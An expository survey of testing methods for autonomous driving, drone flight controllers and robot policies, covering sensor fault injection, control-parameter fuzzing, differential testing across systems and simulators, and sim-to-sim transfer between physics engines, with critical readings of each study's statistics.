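A damaged or dirty sensor also changes the conditions in which the driving software runs. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding et al., 2025) presents FADE, which tests how such faults affect Apollo. Apollo combines camera images with distances from a lidar, a laser scanner, so one sensor can sometimes make up for errors in the other.

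FADE has models of 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. Some represent damage, such as a cracked lens, and others represent outside conditions, such as rain. Each model has parameters that control how severe the fault is. In the rain model, a pixel under a streak of water changes from its original brightness I to

I′ = t·I + (1 − t)·N,

where t is the transparency of the water and N is random noise. The model for a tilted lidar rotates all the measured points. A tilt of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by about 87 centimetres. FADE usually injects one fault at a time, but it combines faults with a common cause, such as strong light that blinds both sensors.

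For each fault, FADE generates 100 scenarios and tests them in five steps:

1. It runs the scenario without the fault and continues only if the car drives safely.
2. It creates four random versions of the fault and runs the same scenario with each.
3. It gives each version two scores. One is the extra risk, calculated as the shortest time to collision without the fault minus the shortest time with it. If these are 4 and 1.5 seconds, the extra risk is 2.5 seconds. The other score adds up the distances between the two cars' positions at each moment.
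4. A genetic algorithm combines and changes the versions with the best scores. It stops when the best four stay the same for three generations.
5. FADE reports a violation only if the car breaks a safety rule with the fault and breaks none without it.

The safety rules cover collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car reached. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier work on camera failures for not checking whether the same violations would have occurred without the fault.

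The table gives results for some of the faults, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment.

| Sensor | Fault | Violations found with 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera | Raindrops | 10.2 |
| Camera | Tilted camera | 0.6 |
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Lidar | Tilted lidar | 95.0 |
| Lidar | Displaced lidar | 90.6 |
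| Lidar | Weak or missing beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |

Apollo relies on the lidar for the positions of obstacles, while the camera mainly helps to classify them. A tilted camera therefore does little harm, but a tilted lidar puts obstacles in the wrong place, and the camera cannot correct this. Missing lidar beams caused fewer violations than a shifted lidar. The camera matters more at traffic lights. When a colour fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through.

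FADE's baseline is a single run, so some scenarios may have passed it by luck. But mist on the lens, tested the same way, caused almost no violations, so chance can account for very few of the 95 violations with a tilted lidar.

FADE searches for the most harmful tilt in each scenario, so the figure of 95 does not mean that 95% of tilted lidars are dangerous. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the range of severities that the search can use. The totals also combine collisions with failures to reach the destination, so if Apollo detected the lidar fault and parked safely, FADE would count this as a violation.

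Random faults can make driving software look much more robust. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) injected random errors into the outputs of modules in Apollo and another driving system, DriveAV, and none of the errors led to a dangerous situation. FADE also found fewer violations with random sampling than with the genetic algorithm.

Tian and colleagues then tested five faults on a real car running Apollo 6.0. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on the lens, turned the lidar, moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both the camera and the lidar. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, they chose ten violations from the simulations and tried to reproduce them, then repeated the whole procedure five times.

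| Fault on the real car | Simulated violations reproduced, on average |
|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Displaced lidar | 80% |
| Tilted lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

About three quarters of the violations recurred on the real car, which is good evidence that the simulated faults are realistic. However, the researchers report these rates only for runs with a fault, so it is unclear how often the real car would have failed when driving past the same boxes without one. They also chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the experiment cannot show whether faults that seemed harmless in simulation are harmless on the road.

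### Control parameters of drones

A drone's flight controller constantly compares its target state, such as a position or an angle, with the state its sensors measure, and corrects the difference. Operators can adjust hundreds of parameters, including how strongly the controller corrects and how far the drone may tilt. In 2019, *RVFUZZER* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) tested these parameters in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used flight control programs, with a simulated quadcopter.

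RVFuzzer needs a test oracle for unstable flight. If r is the state that the controller is aiming for and x is the measured state, it calculates their average difference over a period w:

D(t) = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds, from s = t to s = t + w.

The run fails if D(t) exceeds a threshold. It also fails if r itself moves away from the planned mission, for example when a drone flies steadily in the wrong direction.

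The tool finds the safe range of each parameter by repeatedly halving an interval. For example, if the default is 10 and the maximum is 100, it first tries 55. It then tries 77.5 if the drone flies well, or 32.5 if not. The tool then repeats the search with other parameters at the ends of their safe ranges, and adds wind or sharp turns.

RVFuzzer found 89 bugs, 42 in ArduPilot and 47 in PX4. In 63 cases, the control software accepted a harmful value outside the documented range. In the other 26, the documented range contained harmful values. Kim and colleagues explain that a fixed range ignores differences between drones, the effects of other parameters and the weather. Developers had already fixed two of the bugs. By the time the paper appeared, they had confirmed eight of the other 87 and fixed seven.

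The halving method assumes that flight only gets worse as a value moves away from the default. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, found an exception in the parameter for the height of a motion sensor on the drone. The method tested −2.5, where no problem appeared, and then continued to lower values, so it missed harmful configurations with values between −1 and 0.

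Han and colleagues built LGDFuzzer to search for harmful combinations of 20 ArduPilot parameters in which every value lies within its documented range. They trained a neural network on logs of stable simulated flights to predict the drone's next state. A genetic algorithm then looked for combinations that made the prediction differ most from the logged flight. This was much faster than simulating a flight for every combination. The search produced 2,319 combinations, and 2,036 of them (88%) proved harmful in simulated flights:

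- 968 demanded more thrust than the motors could provide.
- 564 were combinations that ArduPilot rejects before take-off but accepts during a flight.
- 500 made the drone leave its path.
- Two made it freeze in place, and two made it crash.

The researchers also confirmed 106 harmful combinations on real drones, which left their path or crashed.

The neural network's contribution is less clear. Han and colleagues tested it on 1,500 labelled combinations, and it classified 86.9% of them correctly. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 88% of these combinations belonged to the same class, so always guessing that class would have been slightly more accurate. If that class was "harmful" and the sample was random, a random combination would have been harmful about as often as one the search selected. A comparison with random sampling would show how much the network helped.

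The number of harmful combinations is also a poor measure of the number of defects, because one badly chosen range can produce hundreds of them. Correcting the ranges is not easy. Han and colleagues calculated alternative sets that trade safety against flexibility. A narrow set contained 28 of the tested combinations, one of them harmful, while a wide set contained 236, 133 of them harmful.

Later tools changed the oracle or the search. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) translated written safety policies into logical formulas with time limits and checked drones against them. *ConTest* uses Lyapunov functions, which, like energy, decrease as a stable system returns to its target. It found 253 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them previously unknown, and the vendors acknowledged 54. *RisConFix* (2025) uses a language model to repair risky drone configurations.

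### Frame rate, computer load and compressed models

Frame rate had little effect on most driving scores in the MetaDrive experiments, but heavy computer load made CARLA's runs vary more. Load and software options can also interact. For example, an option that allows the planner more calculation steps may improve its paths but delay them. A path that still arrives in time on a powerful test computer may arrive too late on the smaller computer in a car. ConfVE's 95 cases of late modules show that options can affect timing, but a test on one type of computer cannot show which options will cause delays on another. A tester can find out by repeating the comparison on the car's own computer, as in the hardware tests Song and colleagues describe.

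Developers compress a neural network by rounding or removing some of its numbers so that it runs on a smaller computer. This changes both the network's decisions and the time it needs to make them. To separate the two effects, a tester can run both versions in a simulator that waits for each decision, so that only the decisions differ. The tester can then run the original version with different delays to measure the effect of timing. Strictly speaking, comparing the original and compressed models is a cross-system comparison, because the policy has changed.

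### Which failures are defects?

Comparing configurations can show that a setting causes a failure, but not whether the software is defective. That depends mainly on which values the software is supposed to support.

| Setting that causes the failure | Likely defect |
|---|---|
| A value outside the documented range, which the software accepts | Missing or incorrect range check |
| A value within the documented range | Range too wide, or a fault in the control software |
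| Several values, each within its range | No rule against the combination |
| A value that the software rejects before take-off but accepts in flight | Check missing during flight |
| An extreme value that no operator would use | None in the driving behaviour |

Apollo's options are hard to classify because their valid ranges are seldom documented. Chen and colleagues found limits in the code for only 15 of the 197 numeric options in the planning module. In one example, they raised the penalty for acceleration from 1.0 to 8988.8, and the car changed lanes so slowly that it spent too long on the lane boundary. No engineer would choose such a value, so the result supports adding a range check but is not evidence that Apollo plans lane changes badly. The same failure at 1.5 would be much more serious. Testers could therefore find and report the failing value closest to the default.

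Fixing a configuration bug may involve changing more than one number. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that developers fixed most of these bugs by changing the configuration, the build process or the way modules work together. It concluded that repairs need to cover both the code and the configuration.

Sensor faults need a different standard. A broken lens is not a defect in the driving software, but the software may be defective if it keeps driving as if nothing had happened. Whether it is depends on which faults the developer requires the car to detect and what the car should then do.

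### When is a misconfiguration a security weakness?

A misconfiguration becomes a security weakness if someone can use it to cause harm deliberately. Kim and colleagues consider operators who abuse their access and outsiders who impersonate a drone's ground station. Either can change a parameter during a flight with one ordinary-looking command. If the harmful value lies within the documented range, the drone accepts it, and a malicious operator can claim to have followed the manual.

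Kim and colleagues argue that knowing a harmful parameter value helps even an attacker who can already command the drone, because flight controllers reject or compensate for many dangerous commands. Without that knowledge, they say, the attacker would find it harder to cause a crash unnoticed. They accept that an insider could send the drone somewhere else instead.

Extreme values matter more for security than for ordinary testing because an attacker doesn't have to choose sensible ones. Authenticating commands helps against outsiders, but only range checks that also work during flight limit what an insider can do. The risk is lower if a setting is stored in a file that only trusted developers can edit, since anyone with that access could probably change the driving software too.

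## What does comparing several driving systems on the same input show?

Testers can also run different driving systems in the same fixed environment. Any repeatable difference in behavior must then come from the systems, but it does not show which system, if any, is wrong.

### Two early designs

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) searched for images on which similar neural networks disagree. They tested three networks on each of five datasets. The three driving networks were variants of the lane-keeping network DAVE-2, all trained on the same 101,396 images recorded for a Udacity competition.

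The search starts with an image x that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the image in small steps to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ·Fⱼ(x)[c].

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c, and the sum covers every network except j. A larger λ makes the search push network j harder towards a different answer. Another term increases when an image activates neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The search uses the networks' internal gradients to choose each change, so testers need full access to the networks. To keep photographs realistic, the search could only change overall brightness, cover one small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

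Across all 15 networks, the tool found each disagreement in about a second on a laptop. In one example, a DAVE-2 network steered left on the original image but right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The original image helps to identify the network at fault, since all three networks agreed on it and a small change in brightness does not change the correct steering direction.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used simulated flights to compare two complete systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS was the established system and ACAS X its planned replacement. Both accept the same inputs and produce the same kinds of output, so the researchers could swap one for the other. They ran two simulations side by side, identical except for the system, and looked for near collisions, in which two aircraft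 come within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally.

The search controlled the random manoeuvres of the pilots. To find weaknesses of ACAS X, it maximised a score with three parts:

- a large reward R if the aircraft with ACAS X nearly collided, or otherwise minus their closest distance
- minus R if the aircraft with TCAS nearly collided, or otherwise plus their closest distance
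- the logarithms of the probabilities of the manoeuvres, so that likely encounters scored higher than far-fetched ones.

The researchers searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best flight paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the roles, they found 39 near collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Paths from the same starting situation can be close variants, so it is fairer to count the starting situations that led to these near collisions, which were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If both systems were equally weak, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time.

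Much larger random simulations had already found that the probability of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, so the differential search was useful mainly for finding situations in which ACAS X does worse. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X warned too late. The difference came from a deliberate trade-off, not a programming error. Lee and colleagues explain that ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which can be a disadvantage when aircraft climb or descend quickly.

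The two simulations stay identical only until the systems give different advice. The aircraft then fly different paths, and the same random seed can produce different manoeuvres. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the simulated pilots. Testers can check this by rerunning the encounter from the moment the advice differs, using many other seeds.

### From a difference to a failure

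Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum's framework, DiffTest4AV, applies the comparison to images that other people have already recorded. Open datasets contain many rare situations but no rule for judging what a driving system does in them. The outputs of several systems can partly replace such a rule. Woodlief and colleagues designed the framework around three difficulties: a driving system often has several acceptable outputs, rare situations are too numerous to explore fully, and an error must last for some time before it affects the car. The open datasets address the second difficulty. The framework then analyses the outputs in three ways:

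1. A statistical analysis separates meaningful differences from ordinary variation.
2. A severity measure judges how much each difference matters.
3. A sequential analysis looks for differences that persist from one image to the next.

The researchers ran five versions of openpilot, which comma.ai makes and sells for use on public roads, on three image datasets. They report that the framework detected severe, long-lasting failures with high confidence. No car drove in these tests, so they treat such persistent errors as signs of potential failures of the whole vehicle.

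An invented example with simpler rules shows why a tester needs all three analyses. Five versions receive the same frame and turn the front wheels 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 degrees left. The median is 1.0. The first four versions differ from it by at most 0.1 degrees and the last by 2.0, so the last is a clear outlier.

A common rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the average, would miss this outlier. The average is 1.4 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the outlier lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the average. Among n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. For five systems the limit is 1.79, so the rule can never flag anything. Measuring distances from the median avoids this problem.

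The spread also helps when more than one output is acceptable. Suppose a box is in the middle of the road, and the versions steer −2.0, −1.9, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. Two pass it on one side and three on the other. The differences are large, but each output is close to at least one other, and both routes may be safe. The average, 0.4 degrees, would be the worst choice because it leads almost straight into the box.

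The tester can judge severity and persistence by calculating how far the outlier would move the car. In the bicycle model, a car with wheelbase L and wheel angle δ follows a path of curvature tan(δ)/L. If two paths differ in curvature by Δκ, they are about ½·Δκ·s² apart after s metres. The values in the table are for a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a speed of 36 kilometres per hour and 20 frames per second.

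| Difference from the median | Duration | Distance driven | Sideways gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 degrees | 1 frame | 0.5 m | 0.2 cm |
| 2.0 degrees | 30 frames | 15 m | 146 cm |
| 0.05 degrees | 30 frames | 15 m | 4 cm |

After one frame, the car is 2 millimetres to the side and points 0.4 degrees further left, which steering in the next frames can correct. After thirty frames, a car that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is partly outside it. The last row shows why statistics alone are not enough. If the other four versions all gave exactly 1.00 degrees, an output of 1.05 would be an outlier, but it would hardly move the car sideways even after a second and a half.

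Neighbouring images are almost the same, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. Thirty frames in a row are therefore not thirty independent pieces of evidence. A long-lasting difference between the systems' outputs is worse than a brief one mainly because it moves the car further.

### When agreement hides an error

Comparing systems reveals only the failures they do not share. Suppose two systems each fail in 10% of scenes. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of scenes and exactly one fails in 18%, so the comparison can expose 95% of the scenes where at least one fails. If half of each system's failures are shared, both fail in 5% of scenes and exactly one fails in 10%, so the comparison can expose only 67%.

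Systems that share training data are more likely to share failures. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a study of language models, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness for this reason and treats disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely. In its tests, a wrong translation went unnoticed until a second model, tried only because of its cost, gave a different result. The three driving networks in DeepXplore have similar designs and were trained on the same images, so they could all be wrong on the same input.

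Different designs can also share a weakness. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated collisions between dangerously behaving road users and two driving models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. It counted a road user as detected if the model recognised it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. DiffusionDrive detected the road user in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%, so both models usually detected the danger but responded badly. These figures do not show that both models crashed in the same scenes. If both crashed in the same scene, comparing their verdicts would show no difference, but a "no collision" rule would catch both failures.

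The system that disagrees with the others may also be right. When testers compare versions of one product, the newest may be the only one with a certain fault repaired. If they treat the majority result as correct, the repair looks like a failure. Recorded datasets sometimes include another answer for comparison. According to *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), for example, the Udacity data includes the human driver's steering angle for each of its 5,614 test images. That angle can support the minority result, but it is only one of several acceptable answers.

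### Recorded images do not react

A recording follows the original driver's path whatever the tested system does. In the example with five versions, the outlier may steer too far left for thirty frames only because each new image shows the car back in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the images would show the car drifting, and the system might correct the error after five frames. Conversely, a small error that looks harmless on each recorded image may take a real car to a position that the system's training data did not include.

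Tests on recorded drives don't reveal the effects of some changes to a driving system. Comma.ai's announcement of *openpilot 0.10* describes a function that estimates, during the drive, how long the car takes to respond to steering. The company expects this to make steering more accurate on some cars. The car in a recording doesn't respond to the new version, so comparing versions on that recording cannot show whether the function works.

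Real roads have the opposite problem, because the cars react but the scene cannot be repeated. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), traffic at a real junction is never the same twice, and controlling it would endanger other road users. The paper therefore rebuilds real junctions in the CARLA simulator and compares driving models there.

*PCLA* (2025) makes such comparisons easier. It contains nine trained driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, and lets testers put any of them on a vehicle in a scenario of their choice. Testers can switch agents without changing the CARLA version or programming environment. A simulator lets the car react, but it also brings back simulator errors and chance variation.

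### Changing both the system and the simulator

If system A fails a scenario in simulator 1, a tester can narrow down the cause by running system B in the same simulator and system A in a second one. Each run can pass or fail, which gives four possible combinations.

| | A passes in simulator 2 | A fails in simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **B passes in simulator 1** | A mismatch between A and simulator 1, or a weakness of A that only simulator 1 exposes | A fault in A |
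| **B fails in simulator 1** | An error of simulator 1, or a weakness of both systems that only simulator 1 exposes | An impossible scenario, a bad pass rule, a weakness that both systems share, or an error that both simulators share |

A fourth run, with system B in simulator 2, checks the suspected cause. If A alone is at fault, B should pass. If B fails, simulator 2 may be causing failures itself, and the evidence that A is at fault is weaker. If the scenario itself is impossible, B should fail in simulator 2 too.

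The top-left cell is the hardest to interpret because it covers both harmless mismatches and dangerous weaknesses. TCP's failures outside CARLA before its retraining would belong in it if another lane-keeping system had passed the same roads.

Each cell should contain a failure rate from repeated runs rather than the result of a single run. For example, system A might fail in 80% of runs in simulator 1 and 30% in simulator 2, while system B fails in 30% and 20%. The failure rate in simulator 1 is then 50 percentage points higher for A and 10 points higher for B, so 40 points are specific to the combination of A and simulator 1. With ten runs of each combination, the margin of error for that figure is about 53 points, so the result could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, a tester needs about 37 runs of each combination, or 148 in total.

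The multi-simulator experiments described earlier did not run every driving system in every simulator on the same scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues tested each system in a different pair of simulators, so the lower agreement for FrenetiX could come from the system, the simulators or the scenarios. In their lane-keeping study, they ran three driving models in the same three simulators, but the searches for each model produced different roads. Running every model on all the roads in every simulator would separate the effect of the model from that of the simulator.

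Testers can also swap a single module instead of a whole system. If Autoware Mini hits a pedestrian in CARLA but stops in time when it receives the pedestrian's true position, the problem lies in its perception or in the simulated sensor data. Running a different perception module on the same sensor data helps to distinguish these two causes. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that simulator developers support such controlled substitutions and provide synchronised sensor data and reproducible settings. They point out that the method suits systems made of separate modules, where testers can compare or replace detections, planned paths and commands. A single network that turns images directly into a path may not be divided this way, which makes it harder to find which function caused an error.

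## Do robot policies behave the same in different physics engines?

Robotics researchers often train a policy in one physics engine and run it in another before they put it on a real robot. They call this sim-to-sim transfer, or zero-shot transfer if they do not retrain the policy. They usually train the policy in Isaac Gym or its successor, Isaac Lab, which normally use the PhysX engine and simulate thousands of robots at once on a graphics card. They often then run it in MuJoCo, an open-source engine common in robotics research, to catch failures that occur because the policy relies on a quirk of the training engine.

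Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, trained a walking policy for a 270-gram four-legged robot in Isaac Gym, then ran it unchanged in MuJoCo and Isaac Lab before using it on the robot. Other transfers change more than the engine. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes training a second policy in MuJoCo to imitate one trained in Isaac Lab. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a policy that picks up mugs moved from PhysX to the Newton engine without retraining. However, the researchers added a contact check before accepting a grasp and replaced the lift with a standard movement. The test therefore covers how the policy reaches and grips the handle, but not how it lifts the mug.

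### Why engines produce different motion

The simulated motion depends on the engine's time step and on its integration scheme, the formula that computes the new motion. Suppose a light robot joint has inertia I and is slowed by damping D. Over a step of length h, the joint's speed should be multiplied by e^(−Dh/I). An explicit scheme uses the damping force at the start of the step and multiplies the speed by 1 − Dh/I. An implicit scheme uses the force at the end and multiplies the speed by 1/(1 + Dh/I). The table shows these factors for an invented joint with D/I = 800 per second.

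| Time step | Exact factor | Explicit scheme | Implicit scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 2 ms | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.38 |
| 3 ms | 0.09 | −1.40 | 0.29 |

With a 3-millisecond time step, the explicit scheme makes the joint reverse direction and speed up at every step, so the simulated robot shakes violently. The implicit scheme stays stable but brakes the joint too gently.

The motor model affects the same calculation. A motor's rotor spins n times as fast as the joint, where n is the gear ratio, so its inertia is multiplied by n² at the joint. The 270-gram robot's motors have a gear ratio of about 353, which multiplies rotor inertia by about 125,000, while each lower leg weighs only a gram. If the rotor makes the invented joint's inertia five times larger, the explicit factor at 3 milliseconds becomes 0.52, which is harmless. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia to zero by default,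 and *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that this setting causes failure in MuJoCo. With rotor inertia set to 0.005 kg·m², none of the study's test runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo.

Testers can also drive a simulated joint in two ways. In position mode, the engine receives a target angle and calculates the torque itself, while in effort mode a separate controller calculates it. Flores Alvarez and colleagues warn that the two modes can give different results for a robot as light as theirs.

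Contact is harder to match because engines model it differently. MuJoCo treats contact as soft, so bodies can overlap slightly and a force pushes them apart. PhysX treats it as hard and tries to prevent any overlap. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded robot commands in both engines, using object models they had fitted in MuJoCo. They had to adapt the contact and damping settings to PhysX to recover three of the recorded tasks.

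The same friction values can have different effects in different engines. If a gripper has a friction coefficient of 1.0 and a box has 0.4, MuJoCo by default uses the larger value, 1.0, while PhysX uses the average, 0.7. Some engines also approximate the friction limit, which should be equal in all directions, with a four-sided pyramid. If the pyramid fits inside the true limit, friction is up to 29% too weak along the diagonals.

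*PaletteSim* (2026) presents a neural network trained on simulations from PhysX, PyBullet, RaiSim and MuJoCo. Two adjustable numbers control its contact response, so a tester can try responses between those of the four engines. The network cannot reproduce effects missing from all four training set-ups, such as play in the motors.

Physics engines calculate collisions with simplified shapes, and simpler shapes take less time to compute. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) timed simulations of 4,096 copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in Isaac Lab with PhysX. A 20-millisecond control step took 27.5 milliseconds to simulate with three collision boxes per robot, and 54.1 milliseconds with 38 shapes and self-collision, which lets the robot's limbs hit one another.

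A tester can measure the difference between engines without a policy by starting them in the same state and giving them the same command. Lu and Chen did this for one control step from thousands of recorded states of the G1, with a high-precision version of MuJoCo as the reference. The typical error in the joint velocities was about one part in a million for MuJoCo Warp, which runs MuJoCo's equations on a graphics card. It was 5.5% for Genesis, a separate engine. This measurement does not show how a policy will perform, because feedback can correct small differences as well as amplify them.

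### A drop from 97.65% to zero

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports the largest gap of the studies discussed here. It tested GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After extra training on data from LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks in MuJoCo, the policy succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO's tests but in none of 68 industrial pick-and-place scenarios in Isaac Sim. Chance cannot explain this, since even a policy that succeeds in 5% of runs would fail all 68 only about 3% of the time.

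Kim calls the result a cross-simulator gap and says that the environment, camera, language and initial conditions stayed fixed, but other parts of the paper contradict this.

| | LIBERO | ROBOGATE |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | MuJoCo | Newton, in Isaac Sim |
| Rendering | MuJoCo's built-in renderer | Path tracing, which follows simulated light rays |
| Camera | Front and wrist views | A screen capture of 256 × 256 pixels |
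| Scene | LIBERO's objects, tables and lighting | Isaac Sim's own objects, materials, layouts and lighting |
| Task | LIBERO's tabletop tasks | 20 ordinary scenarios and 48 with difficult or randomly varied conditions |
| Commands | LIBERO's own controller | Fixed scaling, then conversion to joint angles |

Several of these differences could each cause complete failure. For example, the ROBOGATE software moves the gripper 2 centimetres in response to a full-scale command. If a policy had learned that this command moves it 5 centimetres, the gripper would stop well short of the object.

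The physics may not have differed much. Newton can run MuJoCo's own solver, as it did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, and Kim does not say which solver ROBOGATE used. More importantly, all 68 failures were missed grasps, which ROBOGATE defines as the gripper closing without touching the object, so contact between gripper and object, where engines often disagree, could not have caused them. The arm's simulated movement might have caused them, but the camera, the scene and the command conversion are at least as plausible causes.

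Kim rules out a fault in the test software because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, which shows that the scenarios are possible. But a scripted controller does not need to interpret camera images or convert a model's commands, so its success is little evidence that those steps work. Six other learned models also scored zero with the same software. One of them collided in 66 runs, and Kim suspects that its commands had the wrong scale.

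A drop this large can also happen within one simulator. Kim cites an earlier study, *LIBERO-PRO*, in which models that had scored above 90% fell almost to zero after changes to the object positions, instructions or starting states. Kim's advice to test a policy in its target environment before deployment is sound whatever the cause. To find the cause, a tester could rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim and replay the joint commands of a successful run, which would test the physics without the camera. Running the policy with MuJoCo's physics and Isaac Sim's images would test the rendering.

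### Changing the engine and little else

The more of the set-up stays fixed, the easier it is to find the cause of a difference between engines. But a success can still be useful when several things change at once. Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained a policy with a 2-millisecond step in position mode and tested it in MuJoCo with a 1-millisecond step in effort mode. The robot still followed its speed commands, so the policy tolerated all the changes together. If the robot had fallen, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

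In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested policies across MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo that simulates many robots at once on ordinary processors. For each of four tasks with the G1 robot, they trained one policy in each engine and ran both policies in both engines for 100 episodes. An episode succeeded if it did not end early. In three tasks, the robot had to copy a recorded movement, so they also measured the average position error of its joints.

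| Task | Training engine | Success in training engine | Success in other engine | Error in training engine (cm) | Error in other engine (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100% | 92% | 5.15 | 5.68 |
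| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 97% | 91% | 5.19 | 5.32 |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 5.96 |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% | 4.31 | 6.20 |

The engine mattered little for walking and dancing. In the shuttle run, the drop in success rate from 100% to 92% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), while the drop from 97% to 91% could be (p = 0.13). Success rates alone can miss differences between engines. In the wall flip, every attempt succeeded, but the position error grew by 33% for one policy and 44% for the other.

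Both wall-flip policies got worse when they moved to the other engine, so each had apparently adapted to the engine in which it learned. If one engine simply made the flip harder, the policy trained there would have improved in the easier engine. Jia and colleagues tested only one trained policy per engine and task, so another training run might transfer better or worse. The comparison is also limited because the engines do not accept all the same settings. For example, MuJoCoUni can randomly vary the rotor inertia during training, but MotrixSim cannot.

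### When one setting matters more than the engine

Lu and Chen built NablaEngine, a fast physics engine for the G1, and trained policies in it to copy 40 recordings of human movement. They then scored the final policies in both NablaEngine and MuJoCo Warp, using the same robot model and solver settings. The average score was 0.930 in each engine, where 1 means perfect copying.

Less-trained policies scored up to 0.014 higher in their training engine. This difference may be due to chance, because rescoring a policy in MuJoCo Warp can change its result by 0.01 to 0.04 if the robot falls during one of the recordings. Both engines implement MuJoCo's equations, so the experiment shows that two programs for the same physics are interchangeable for these policies, but not that MuJoCo and PhysX would be.

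The self-collision setting had a much larger effect. Lu and Chen also tested policies trained with another method, InstantTrack, whose original simulation had no self-collision. These policies scored 0.87 there and 0.75 in NablaEngine. Turning on self-collision in MuJoCo Warp also gave 0.75, so a tester who compared only the first two scores might have wrongly blamed the new engine. The different collision shapes accounted for about 0.02, and raising solver iterations from 10 to 100 had no measurable effect.

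A policy trained without self-collision can learn movements in which an arm passes through the body. A later version of InstantTrack trained with self-collision reached 0.890, compared with 0.900 in the original simulation. The robot can therefore copy the recordings almost as well when its limbs can collide, and most of the earlier drop came from the mismatch between training and testing.

### A result that may not have existed in the first engine

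Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, designed a reward to make a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly, and measured smoothness by the acceleration of its joints. In one long training run in MuJoCo, this acceleration was 59.5% lower than with an earlier method. When they tried to transfer the improvement to Isaac Lab, with the same robot body and task, the acceleration was only 2.2% lower. Increasing the weight of the smoothness reward by a factor of 50 to 60, to match the reward's size in MuJoCo, did not help.

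The time step apparently changed along with the engine in this test, since Fu and colleagues suggest repeating it in Isaac Lab with MuJoCo's time step. They nevertheless describe the engine as the only change.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the time step separately in MuJoCo by replacing the usual 0.015 seconds with 1/60 of a second. The new step is only 11% longer, but MuJoCo had been dividing the old one into five substeps of 3 milliseconds. Without substeps, each physics step became more than five times longer. Joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, which they attribute to sudden contact forces that the substeps had smoothed out.

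This makes the time step a plausible cause of the gap between engines, but the researchers retrained the policy for the test, so the fivefold rise may come partly from the new policy walking differently. Running one unchanged policy with both time steps would separate the two effects.

The original improvement is also uncertain. When Fu and colleagues repeated the MuJoCo training from scratch three times, joint acceleration was only 7.2% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). The 2.2% reduction in Isaac Lab is not clearly different from that. The improvement may have been small to begin with, rather than lost in the new engine. Testers can avoid this problem by repeating a result in the first engine before they try to transfer it.

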